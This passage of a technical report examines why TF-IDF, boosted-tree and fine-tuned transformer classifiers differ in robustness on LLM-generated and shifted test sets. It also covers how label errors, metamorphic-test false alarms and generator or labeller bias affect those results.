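| Book and film contents | 84.59 | 74.01 | 96.59 | 97.09 |
| Music | 86.74 | 73.48 | 96.57 | 97.04 |

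The paper does not specify which suite the topic figures come from, but only the training suite with paraphrases fits them. Accuracy on a whole suite must lie between the lowest and highest accuracy on its parts. BERT's scores on both suites from held-out reviews are below 96.50%, its lowest topic score, and logistic regression's 88.85% on the training suite without paraphrases is above 88.43%, its highest. The topic results therefore concern cases based on reviews that the classifiers were trained on, and can't be read as a breakdown of the first table.

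LightGBM is about 9 to 11 points more accurate on toy quality than on the other topics. A lack of training reviews can't explain its lower accuracy on the others, because toys are the smallest of the five product categories. The accuracy of each of the other classifiers varies by less than 4 points between topics, so the breakdown by topic barely helps a model reviewer decide where to look for their faults.

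### Other explanations for the gap

Li and colleagues interpret the results as a weakness in generalisation that test accuracy did not reveal, and they recommend using such cases to choose between models. But the suite differs from the reviews in several ways, each of which could affect the gap.

Length is the most obvious difference. The cases are mostly single sentences, so a classifier that counts words has far fewer to work with than in a full review. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on full-length IMDb film reviews by ordinary viewers and tested them on short sentences by professional critics. A classifier based on word counts fell from 85.9% to 78.3%, and BERT fell from 91.8% to 87.6%. BERT's lead grew from 5.9 to 9.3 points, although people had written every text. An older kind of neural network,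 which reads words in order but lacks BERT's pretraining, fell further, from 89.9% to 63.7%.

In that experiment, the writers changed along with the length. *Text Length Adaptation in Sentiment Classification* (Amplayo, Lim and Hwang, 2019) included a cleaner comparison, using long and short restaurant reviews from Yelp. The long ones average 249 words and the short ones 22. The paper compared classifiers trained on long reviews with classifiers trained on short ones, using either word counts or BERT, and tested them all on short reviews. Training on long reviews instead of short ones lowered the score by 5.8 points with word counts and 4.5 with BERT. The losses were 4.2 and 5.3 points for English film reviews, and 17.5 and 3.0 for Korean ones. Each test set had only 400 texts, so differences of a point or so mean little, and the two methods lost about the same amount in English.

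Together the two studies make it likely that text length explains part of the drop in logistic regression and LightGBM. Their results differ on whether short texts hurt classifiers based on word counts more than BERT, so it is unclear whether length can also explain BERT's growing lead. It is also unclear why BERT lost 4 to 5 points on short English texts in both studies but nothing in the experiment with Llama 2.

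The clarity of the cases could be the reason. Customers' reviews often mix praise and criticism, and some have a star rating that doesn't match the text, so even a very good classifier makes errors on them. The researchers told Llama 2 to write clearly, then removed ten cases with mixed feelings. The removal can't have mattered much, since ten cases are only about 2% of the suite. But if the whole suite is easier to judge than the reviews, every classifier would score higher on it. BERT could then have a gap of zero because the clearer content offset a loss from the unfamiliar style. The clearer content would have helped logistic regression too, so its 6.4-point gap may understate how much the unfamiliar style lowers its score.

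Llama 2 also used different words, such as "engrossing" where the customer had called the game addictive. A word that is rare or absent in the training reviews is of little or no use to a classifier that counts words. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) compared TripAdvisor hotel reviews with versions written by an LLM and found systematic differences in the text. Such differences can affect a classifier's output. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers that guess an author's traits predicted an older person more often after GPT-3.5 had rewritten the text.

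The paraphrases are the experiment's best evidence on wording, because they keep the subject and, in the published example, roughly the length. The extended suite includes the original cases, so its accuracy understates the effect of rewording. On the paraphrases alone, accuracy is about 81.6% for logistic regression, 5 points lower than on the originals, and about 73.6% for LightGBM, 7 points lower. DistilBERT and BERT lose about 0.2 points each.

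Wrong labels on the paraphrases can't explain this, because they would lower an accurate classifier's score too, and BERT still agreed with 95.8% of the labels. Changing the words is therefore enough to hurt the classifiers that count words, even when the texts were already short. The step from reviews to the original cases changed length, clarity and wording together, so the 6.4-point difference can't be divided among them.

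A classifier that fails on unfamiliar wording does have a weakness, so this explanation doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, but it does affect how much the weakness matters. If customers rarely write phrases like "a lackluster reading experience with too much redundancy", the 82.44% is a poor guide to performance on the reviews a shop will receive. If many customers have an LLM polish their reviews, one of the situations Ziv and colleagues studied, the suite could be closer to future reviews than the held-out set from 2015 is. Their recommender system, a neural network trained on human reviews, still worked well on LLM-written ones. That agrees with the results for BERT and DistilBERT but isn't evidence about TF-IDF.

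The last difference is that Ribeiro and colleagues grouped their tests by capability, such as negation, whereas Li and colleagues grouped theirs by subject. A classifier might get a case about toy quality wrong because of a negation, a rare word or a comparison with another product. "Kids aren't impressed with this set" contains a negation, while the sentence about the engrossing game contains "unable" and is still praise. The paper doesn't report how many cases contain such constructions or how the classifiers did on them. The results therefore don't show that logistic regression fails because it has no access to word order, although that is a natural guess.

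### Runs that would separate the explanations

Li and colleagues described their study as ongoing and said they would test more datasets. They posted the paper on 31 July 2024 and revised it on 8 August. There seems to be no later version with more data, and no replication with the same kinds of classifier. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) cites the study but is about models that write text. Because the classifiers are small and the cases short, others could repeat the experiment with little computing power, and a few more runs would make it much more informative.

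| Extra run | If length causes the gap | If Llama 2's wording causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Score real one-sentence reviews | Logistic regression falls to about 86% | It stays near 93% |
| Have Llama 2 rewrite full reviews at their original length | It stays near 93% | It falls |
| Have several LLMs write the suite | The gap is similar for all of them | The gap depends on the LLM |

The held-out set already contains some very short reviews, such as "Great album Great album", so the first run could start with those and need no new data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository also offers 3,000 single sentences from reviews on Amazon, IMDb and Yelp, half positive and half negative. The people who collected them tried to choose sentences that are clearly one or the other. These sentences resemble the suite in length and clarity, but customers wrote them. With the 1,000 sentences from Amazon, an accuracy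 near 86% would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish it from 93%. The products may differ from those in the training reviews, so if accuracy dropped, it would still be necessary to check whether unfamiliar subjects were the cause.

Using several generators would also show whether the size of the gap depends on the classifiers or on Llama 2. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) ranked language models using question sets written by LLMs and sets written by people. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.923 when Llama 4 Maverick wrote the questions and 0.742 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one case, GPT-4.1 mini's questions were so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Those were exam questions rather than reviews, but an LLM that writes very plain reviews could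 make the gap between logistic regression and BERT disappear in the same way.

Each classifier should also be trained several times, since D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with the same held-out accuracy can differ on other tests. Repeated training matters most for the eight-case difference between BERT and DistilBERT. Hendrycks and colleagues found that distillation, the method used to make DistilBERT smaller, can reduce robustness to new kinds of text. One trained version of each transformer isn't enough to tell whether that happened here.

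The easiest addition would be to read the errors, which needs no computation. Logistic regression and LightGBM made at most 157 different errors on the suite, so one person could read them all in an afternoon and note which contain a negation, a rare word or a doubtful label. To find out whether any of these raises the failure rate, the reader would also have to count how often it occurs among the cases that the classifiers got right.

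## Why linear, boosted and transformer classifiers fail differently

When Llama 2 reworded its test cases, logistic regression and LightGBM lost 5 to 7 percentage points, while the two transformers lost almost nothing. The way each classifier computes its score partly explains the difference. A kettle review that says "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't" should be labelled positive, but four of the five sentiment classifiers in the CheckList experiment failed on most sentences of this kind.

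### Linear models add up single words

Suppose that a logistic regression on single words has the following invented coefficients.

| Word | TF-IDF weight | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 2.0 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| wasn't | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| would | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| thought | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| but | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| I, it, be | 0.0 | | 0.0 |
| Constant | | | +0.2 |
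| Total (z) | | | −4.0 |

The probability of a positive review is 1/(1 + e^4.0), or 0.02. The ending "but it wasn't" makes the error worse, because without it the total would be −3.3 and the probability 0.04. "Wasn't" has a negative coefficient here because customers use it more often in complaints, and the classifier adds the same coefficient whatever the word refers to.

If the customer replaces "awful" with "execrable" and no training review contains that word, it has no coefficient and contributes nothing. The total rises to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31, and the label depends on "wasn't" and a few words that carry little opinion. In the simpler sentence "I thought it was execrable", only "thought" and the constant contribute. They add up to +0.1, so the classifier marks a scathing review as positive with a probability of 0.52, compared with 0.04 if the customer had written "awful".

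A classifier can use runs of characters as features instead of words. This helps with "awfull" and "awfully", which share most of their letters with "awful". It doesn't help with synonyms such as "dreadful", because the "ful" that "dreadful" shares with "awful" also appears in "wonderful". *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a study of classifiers for fraudulent text messages, adds that extra spaces inside words break up the familiar runs.

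Adding word pairs as features lets a linear classifier handle the simplest negations. If "bad" contributes −1.5 and "not" contributes −0.5, the total for "not bad" is negative. A feature for the pair that contributes +2.5 makes the total positive. But each pair needs its own coefficient, and "not execrable" has none if it never occurred in training. Developers also tend to drop rare pairs to save memory.

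Word pairs don't fix the error on the kettle review, because two words separate "awful" from "wasn't". The three-word sequence "but it wasn't" doesn't fix it either, because a single coefficient can't both raise the score after "I thought it would be awful" and lower it after "I thought it would be great". The pair "awful but" does connect the two halves of the sentence, but giving it a large positive coefficient would wrongly raise the score of "awful but cheap".

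### Boosted trees and missing words

A word that is absent from a text has a TF-IDF weight of zero, so every comparison on that word sends the text down the same default branch as the training reviews without it. Those reviews mix praise and complaints, so the branch usually ends in a small score. Here are four invented trees with one comparison each.

| Word checked | Score if present | Score if absent | "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't" | The same with "execrable" | "It was execrable" |
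|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | −1.2 | +0.1 | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| great | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| refund | −1.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| wasn't | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | −1.6 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Probability of positive | | | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Every text without these words takes the default branch in all four trees and comes out as positive with the same probability, including "It was execrable" and "It was sublime".

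Real boosted classifiers have more trees, but they still use far fewer words than a linear model does. With LightGBM's default settings of 100 trees and at most 31 end points per tree, the classifier has at most 3,000 comparisons, many of which test the same strongly predictive words. Each end point must also hold at least 20 training texts by default, so a word that occurs in only 15 reviews can't get a branch of its own, although logistic regression can still give it a coefficient.

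Short texts are more likely to contain none of the words that the boosted trees check. Suppose each word of a review has a 5% chance of being one of those words. A 100-word review then has a 0.6% chance of containing none of them (0.95^100), but a ten-word sentence has a 60% chance. If logistic regression has useful coefficients for 15% of words, the same sentence has only a 20% chance of containing none of those. This could be one reason why LightGBM had the largest accuracy gap on Llama 2's one-sentence cases, though nobody has checked which branches those cases took.

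A tree can give the combination of "awful" and "wasn't" its own score only if enough training reviews contain both words. If "awful" occurs in 1% of 32,847 reviews and "wasn't" independently occurs in 3%, about ten reviews contain both, fewer than LightGBM's default minimum for a leaf.

### What pretraining gives a transformer

A transformer such as BERT keeps rare words in its input by splitting them into shorter pieces from its vocabulary. The pieces alone are of limited use, because the "ex" in "execrable" also begins "excellent". Pretraining helps more, because "execrable" and "awful" appear in similar contexts, such as before "acting" or "service", and a network that learns to predict hidden words develops similar vectors for both.

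Suppose BERT represented each word with two numbers instead of 768, with "awful" as (−0.9, 0.2) and "execrable" as (−0.7, 0.3). If fine-tuning on reviews with "awful" gives the final layer the coefficients 3 and 0, "awful" contributes −2.7 and "execrable" −2.1, even though no labelled review contained "execrable". However, words that appear in similar contexts don't always have similar meanings, since both "awful" and "wonderful" occur before "acting".

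The network can also use "but it wasn't", since each layer revises the numbers for "awful" using the other words, but whether it does so depends on training. If following the strongest opinion word gives the right answer for nearly all labelled reviews, the few with a revised opinion have little influence on the network. RoBERTa, for example, correctly classified only about one in ten cases like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong."

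Pretraining doesn't prevent shortcuts either. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to recognise fake news in Urdu. The model's F1 was 0.929 on held-out articles from the same dataset, 7 points above the TF-IDF models, but 0.005 on another dataset, where it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles as fake. About half of those articles were fake, so its accuracy must have been close to 50%, which is not as bad as an F1 of 0.005 looks but no better than guessing. A model trained on the second dataset and tested on the first had an F1 of 0.771, so the outcome depends heavily on the training data.

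### Film reviews edited to reverse the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn positive IMDb film reviews into negative ones and the reverse, then tested several kinds of classifier on the same edited texts. The workers had to keep each review coherent and change nothing unnecessary. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a remark about a sports film scene and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%.

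The classifiers were trained on unedited reviews and tested on 488 other reviews and edited versions of those 488. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The SVM (support vector machine) is a linear classifier that adds up a contribution from each word, as does naive Bayes. The LSTM is an older neural network that reads words in order, and it was not pretrained here.

| Classifier | 1,707 training reviews: original | Edited | 19,000 training reviews: original | Edited |
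|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on TF-IDF | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| Naive Bayes on TF-IDF | 74.9 | 47.3 | 84.3 | 42.8 |
| LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 86.3 | 68.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The SVM does no better than chance on the edited reviews, and the words with the largest coefficients may explain why. "Romantic", "lives" and "both" had positive coefficients, while "horror", "script", "minutes" and "cannot" had negative ones. An editor who reverses the opinion has no reason to change most of these words. If they add +1 to a positive review's score and the words that express the opinion add another +1, the total is +2. After the edit, the opinion words contribute −1 and the total is 0.

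Kaushik and colleagues confirmed that the unedited text carries information about the label. After training on reviews with the edited passages removed, the SVM still classified 57.8% of the original test reviews correctly, and BERT 49.2%. More data from the same source helped little, as the theory of shortcuts predicts. With 19,000 training reviews, the SVM was still 27 points less accurate on edited reviews than on the originals, and naive Bayes did worse on edited reviews than it had with less data.

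The LSTM also had access to word order but still fell to 55.7%, so word order alone doesn't explain why BERT held up better. An LSTM with pretrained word representations scored 66.7%, which suggests that pretraining helped protect BERT, although BERT is also a larger and different kind of network.

Wrong labels can't explain the SVM's failure, since an SVM trained on edited reviews got 91.2% of the edited test reviews right. BERT could learn to tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so its own 5-point drop may be due as much to the editors' style as to the reversed opinions.

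### Reviews from another source

Edited reviews are an extreme test because they keep everything except the opinion. Linear models do better when the texts are unedited but come from a different source. Kaushik and colleagues also trained classifiers on 3,400 unedited film reviews and tested them on other collections. The SVM's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 74.7% on Amazon product reviews and to 81.8% on Yelp reviews, while BERT's fell from 90.2% to 80.0% and 85.3%. BERT was more accurate throughout, but its losses on these two collections were about as large as the SVM's. The SVM lost much more than BERT only on tweets, where it dropped 23.9 points and BERT dropped 10.9.

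Hendrycks and colleagues found larger differences between the classifier families when they switched between long and short film reviews than when they switched between types of restaurant. For the restaurant test, they trained classifiers on reviews of American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese restaurants and tested each on the other three groups. Averaged over the twelve combinations, the word-count classifier lost 2.5 points and BERT lost 0.8. But when trained on Chinese restaurants, the word-count classifier did at least as well on the other groups as on Chinese ones, while BERT lost 1.0 to 1.6 points.

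Their experiment also tested a classifier that averaged the word2vec vectors of all the words in a review. These vectors are learned in pretraining and are similar for related words, but don't depend on context. The classifier's accuracy fell from 84.8% on long film reviews to 68.5% on short ones, a drop more than twice as large as the one with plain word counts. Giving synonyms similar vectors is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust.

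Whether a shop can catch unfamiliar texts by their low confidence depends on the classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues gave classifiers trained on short film reviews some newsgroup posts about subjects such as motorcycles and computer hardware. Given a random post and a random film review, the word-count classifier was more confident about the post 83% of the time, whereas BERT was more confident about the review 83% of the time. The posts' length may explain the word-count classifier's confidence, because many small contributions can add up to a large total. Low confidence may still pick out short texts made of unknown words, such as "execrable", which received a probability of 0.52.

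Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), however, compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than traditional models on noisy data.

### Comparisons from 2026

Four recent studies compared TF-IDF models with fine-tuned transformers on new sources.

In *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026) sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they require, such as remembering or analysing. They trained an SVM and BERT on each of five datasets in turn and tested them on the other four. *Baszta* (2026) trained filters for unsafe Polish text and tested them on an outside dataset. Its linear model used words, word pairs and runs of characters, and its transformer was HerBERT, a Polish version of BERT.

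In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) studied classifiers that assign each line from government purchase records to one of thousands of product codes. California's lines have a median length of 19 characters, while Washington's are full product titles from Amazon. Gupta compared a random split with one that puts whole suppliers into the test set. In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on French accident reports from construction and tested them on reports from metalwork, chemicals and a cleaning company. The classifiers had to decide whether a short passage describes the work situation, a hazard, the accident or its consequence.

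| Study and measure (0 to 100) | TF-IDF model: same source | New source | Fine-tuned transformer: same source | New source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faraji and colleagues, average F1 | 76 | 51 | 83 | 55 |
| *Baszta*, macro F1 | 87 | 46 | 91 | 50 |
| Gupta, California, accuracy | 46 | 34 | 44 | 33 |
| Gupta, Washington, accuracy | 79 | 78 | 87 | 86 |
| Yapi and colleagues, balanced accuracy | | 75 | | 86 |

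In the four rows with both figures, the two kinds of model lose about the same number of points. The transformer usually stays ahead on the new source because it was already ahead on the old one. The result was very different for the edited reviews and Llama 2's paraphrases, which change the words a linear model depends on. A new source can also bring new subjects, different labelling habits and a different mix of categories, and a transformer has no particular protection against those. The comparison depends on the measure too, since on *Baszta*'s micro F1, which gives common categories more influence, HerBERT lost 18 points and the linear model 24.

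On the California data, naive Bayes scored slightly higher than DistilBERT under all four data splits Gupta tried, though by less than half a point in one of them. Abbreviated lines such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT" hardly resemble the books and Wikipedia articles used in pretraining, which may be why DistilBERT gained so little from pretraining there. On Washington's product titles, DistilBERT led naive Bayes by 6 to 8 points. Short texts therefore don't automatically favour transformers. Llama 2's cases were also short, but they were ordinary sentences.

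The amount of labelled data also matters. Faraji and colleagues' smallest dataset has 126 questions, about 100 of them for training. BERT trained on these averaged an F1 of 0.38 on the other datasets, compared with 0.50 for the SVM. BERT's average was higher than the SVM's with each of the other four training sets.

### Prompted language models

An LLM that classifies from instructions alone has no task-specific training set from which to learn shortcuts. In one test, Faraji and colleagues gave GPT-5 no example questions, and its F1 was between 0.71 and 0.76 on all five datasets. These scores are well above the trained classifiers' averages of 0.51 and 0.55 on new datasets, but below BERT's 0.83 on familiar ones. They also suggest that differences in labelling between teachers can't explain the whole drop, unless the questions and their labels were in GPT-5's training data.

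*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Two transformers fine-tuned on one emotion dataset scored 16.3 and 9.5 points lower on others. The best prompted systems and the small model Decider outscored the transformer with the larger drop by 11.5 to 15.5 points on average. Fine-tuning even made the other transformer slightly worse on new datasets than the public version it started from, scoring 0.596 compared with 0.616.

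Labelled examples in the prompt can bring back some of the dependence on the source. *What Transfers Under Source Shift?* (2026) tested LLMs on classifying companies' climate disclosures, giving them the labelled examples most similar to each new text. This improved results by about 8 points on texts from the same source as the examples, but by only 0.5 to 1 point on texts from another source, and some models got worse.

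### Separating the features from the classifier

A fine-tuned transformer differs from logistic regression on TF-IDF in both its features and its training. Researchers can separate the effects of the two by feeding embeddings, the numbers a transformer produces for each text, into a simple classifier without fine-tuning the transformer. Yapi and colleagues did this on the accident reports and got a balanced accuracy of 76.9% in the new sectors, only 1.9 points above TF-IDF. Fine-tuning raised it to about 85.7%, so most of the transformer's advantage there came from adapting it to the task.

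Gupta tested different features with the same classifier, which gave each purchase line the code of the most similar training line. On lines whose exact text wasn't in the training data, embeddings raised accuracy from 29.2% to 34.8% for California and from 73.9% to 76.6% for Washington. Embeddings can do better when labelled data are scarce. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* trained logistic regression and XGBoost on 189 German public comments about nuclear waste sites, using word counts, TF-IDF and embeddings. Logistic regression on embeddings was significantly more accurate than every other combination and than LLMs given no examples. The test comments came from the same source as the training comments, so the result doesn't measure robustness.

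There is much less evidence on boosted trees, because few studies compare them with a linear model on the same features and the same shifted texts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for classifiers trained to recognise AI-written text from 30 measures of style, such as the number of words and the share of pronouns. XGBoost's F1 fell from 96.9 on the original dataset to 67.2 on another, while logistic regression's fell from 95.5 to 76.5. With the datasets swapped, XGBoost's F1 stayed at about 78.5 and logistic regression's rose from 75.5 to 82.8.

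Logistic regression therefore did better on the new dataset both times. XGBoost's fixed thresholds may have hurt it. Human texts in the first dataset average 695 words and AI texts 575, but texts in the second average about 250, so a comparison such as "more than 600 words" would send most of the second dataset's texts down the same branch. Pudasaini and colleagues had also used XGBoost to choose the 30 measures, which may have favoured it on the original data. Their results are weak evidence about the trees in the kettle example, because a measure of style has a value for every text, whereas most words are absent from any given review.

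## How far the test cases can be trusted

Low accuracy on a test suite counts against a classifier only if the test cases are sound. Sometimes a classifier's correct answer is counted as an error because the test case has the wrong label.

In a task with two classes, a classifier matches the stated label when both are right or when both are wrong. Let a be the classifier's true accuracy and e the label error rate, the share of cases whose stated answer is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

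observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a classifier's true accuracy is 96% and 7% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy would be 0.96 × 0.93 + 0.04 × 0.07 = 0.896, or 89.6%. Wrong labels alone can therefore produce a gap of 6.4 points, as large as the gap for logistic regression on Llama 2's cases. A 7% error rate is realistic, since annotators disagreed with about that share of GPT-HateCheck's labels even after filtering, though the share was under 1% for HateCheck.

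Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of good classifiers more than that of poor ones. If 7% of the labels are wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 96% scores 89.6%, a drop of 6.4 points, while one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 75.8%, a drop of 4.2 points. The difference between the two shrinks from 16 points to 13.8, but their order stays the same.

The formula also limits how much wrong labels can explain, because no classifier with an accuracy above 50% can score higher than 1 − e. BERT matched 95.97% of the labels on Llama 2's cases, so at most about 4% of them were wrong. With e = 0.0403, the formula gives logistic regression a true accuracy of 89.6%, compared with the observed 86.4%. Wrong labels could therefore account for at most half of its gap.

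All of this assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the labelling errors. If the classifier with 96% accuracy never errs on a mislabelled case, it scores 89%. If all its errors fall on mislabelled cases, it scores 97%, which is higher than its true accuracy. Some overlap is likely because ambiguous sentences are difficult for both the classifier and the labeller. A classifier that shares the labeller's mistakes can therefore score higher than a more accurate one.

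### False alarms

Invariance and directional tests need no labels, but they rely on each edit affecting the meaning as intended. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) examined how often edits do so. They collected 191 rules for such tests from 44 papers and applied 36 of them to three LLMs (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2) on four tasks, including sentiment analysis. Ordinary code made the simple edits, such as swapping letters, and Hermes 2 made the harder ones, such as paraphrases.

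The average failure rate over 561,267 test runs was 18%. The researchers then read three reported failures from nearly every combination of rule, task and model. The paper gives the total as 937 in one place and 967 in another. About 62% of these failures were real faults and 38% were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), the team's paper about its testing tool, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and task.

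These are some of the rules with the highest failure rates:

| Edit | Expected effect | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two names in a one-way relation, such as parent and child | The opposite relation | 80% |
| Remove keywords | A different answer | 39% |
| Replace a word with another of the same category | The same answer | 37% |
| Replace words with their opposites | A different answer | 27% |
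| Add a negation | A different answer | 27% |
| Replace letters with random characters | The same answer | 23% |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | A stronger sentiment | 21% |

A high failure rate can result from weak models or from a flawed rule. For instance, a rule that expects an added negation to reverse a review's sentiment is wrong when the negated phrase carries no opinion. Cho and colleagues list the name-swapping rule among those with many failures and few false alarms. But they warn that the relation between two names often has several correct descriptions, which their software may count as failures. This makes the 80% hard to interpret.

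Bad edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One rule for misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few readers would recognise. Replacing "great" with "superb" can justifiably raise a sentiment score, though it should leave many other answers unchanged. Other false alarms arose when software compared free-text answers. In question answering, 31% of false alarms came from different ways of saying that the answer was unknown. The task with three fixed labels avoided this comparison problem, so someone testing a text classifier mainly needs to check the edits.

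Multiplying the 18% failure rate by 0.62 suggests a real failure rate of about 11%. This figure is rough because the researchers read the same number of failures for each rule, however often it failed.

Rerunning the tests doesn't remove the false alarms, and a failure that appears every time is not more likely to be real. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine times. Of the failures they had identified by hand as real faults, 21% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit. These false alarms recur because the bad edit is the same in every run, even though an LLM's answers vary.

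The tests also missed many errors. According to the datasets' labels, the LLMs answered about 37% of the original inputs incorrectly. The rules flagged only about a quarter of these errors, probably because the LLMs often made the same error on the edited input.

### The style of generated text

Even when every label is right, the style of generated text can create shortcuts for a classifier. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) looked at pairs of sentences in which the second may or may not follow from the first. The two sentences had more words in common in LLM-written pairs than in the original ones, and shared words were a stronger sign that the second sentence followed. A classifier that only counts shared words would therefore do better on the generated pairs, making its weakness harder to detect.

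Test cases written by language models don't always differ from human-written ones in the same direction. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo wrote significantly shorter questions about negation than people did. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that LLMs wrote longer search queries than people did. A tester therefore has to measure the difference for each suite.

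### Shared blind spots

Many suites use one LLM to write the cases and another to label them. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* had too many texts for people to read, so it used GPT-5 mini to decide which were hateful. The researchers checked 900 of the model's labels by hand and disagreed with 112, or 12.4%.

GPT-5 mini's error rate varied widely with the model that wrote the text. Its labels were wrong for 36% of the texts by OPT, an older open model, but for only 1% of those by GPT-3.5. It made no errors on texts by GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS, but these models had refused most requests and produced nothing hateful, so their texts were easy to label. When GPT-5 mini mislabelled OPT's texts, it usually marked a harmless text as hateful. Using these labels would therefore raise the score of a detector that makes the same mistake and lower the score of one that correctly marks those texts as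 harmless.

The choice of labeller may have influenced the ranking of detectors. OpenAI's omni-Moderation came first on the texts labelled by GPT-5 mini, which is also from OpenAI. On the original HateBench texts, which people had labelled, the open detector TweetHate came first with an F1 of 0.844, and omni-Moderation scored 0.838. The researchers think the shared developer probably explains omni-Moderation's success, but the two collections also contain different texts, which could also explain the change in ranking.

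*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* found a similar effect in search. GPT-4 gave search systems higher scores than human judges did, and it favoured systems and queries that resembled its own output.

A model doesn't always benefit from its own test cases, though. Hermes 2 made many of the edits in the experiment by Cho and colleagues, yet it had the highest failure rate of the three LLMs, at 21%. GPT-4 had the lowest, at 14%. Hermes 2 may be a weaker model, which would mask any advantage.

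### The choice of generator

Results also depend on which LLM wrote the cases. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *HateBench* that hate speech detectors did worse on text from newer LLMs. Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of the harmless texts by GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those by GPT-4. Both figures cover only harmless texts, so a difference in the share of hateful texts can't explain the drop.

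A suite from one generator could therefore lead to the wrong choice of detector. These are some of the F1 scores in *HateBench*:

| Detector | Texts by GPT-3.5 | Texts by GPT-4 | Texts by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

Of these three, OpenAI's service did best on GPT-3.5's texts, but TweetHate did best on GPT-4's texts and on texts written by people. The 2026 replication used different cut-offs on the same generated texts and again found a large drop for Perspective, from 0.933 on GPT-3.5's texts to 0.613 on GPT-4's.

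### Agreement with tests written by people

A generated test that is easier than one written by people is still useful for choosing between models if it ranks them in the same order. To compare the two kinds of test, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. After they had refined the prompts several times, 72.8% of the negation questions and 88.7% of the quantity questions met the original guidelines. They then kept only the valid questions for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the answer, and gave the old and new versions to five LLMs.

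The table shows accuracy for negation and F1 for quantities, both in per cent.

| Model | Negation: by people | By GPT-4 Turbo | Quantities: by people | By GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

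Every model scored higher on the generated version. The models kept the same order on quantities, but on negation GPT-4o moved from last to first. The negation scores are closer together, and chance may have contributed to the change. The percentages for the human-written version fit 116 questions, which would give each model a standard error of about 4 points.

Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students to compare the generated cases with the originals. These raters judged 77.4% of the generated paraphrases valid, compared with 64.5% of the human ones, and often preferred the generated cases. But cases that follow the instructions closely may be easier for a classifier than human-written ones, because people tend to add unexpected details. A suite can therefore pass a careful label check but miss a classifier's weaknesses because its cases are too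 easy.

Other comparisons have given mixed results. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, the correlation between accuracy on generated and human-written exam questions was 0.743. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) ranked five LLMs that answer questions from retrieved documents. Human and generated tests often ranked the models quite differently, and for some measures the rank correlation was negative. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) found that five models recognised contradictions between documents about as well in 282 generated cases as in 27 natural ones, but their answers were less faithful to the documents in the generated cases. Even where average scores are similar, the two sets of cases may not rank the models in the same order.

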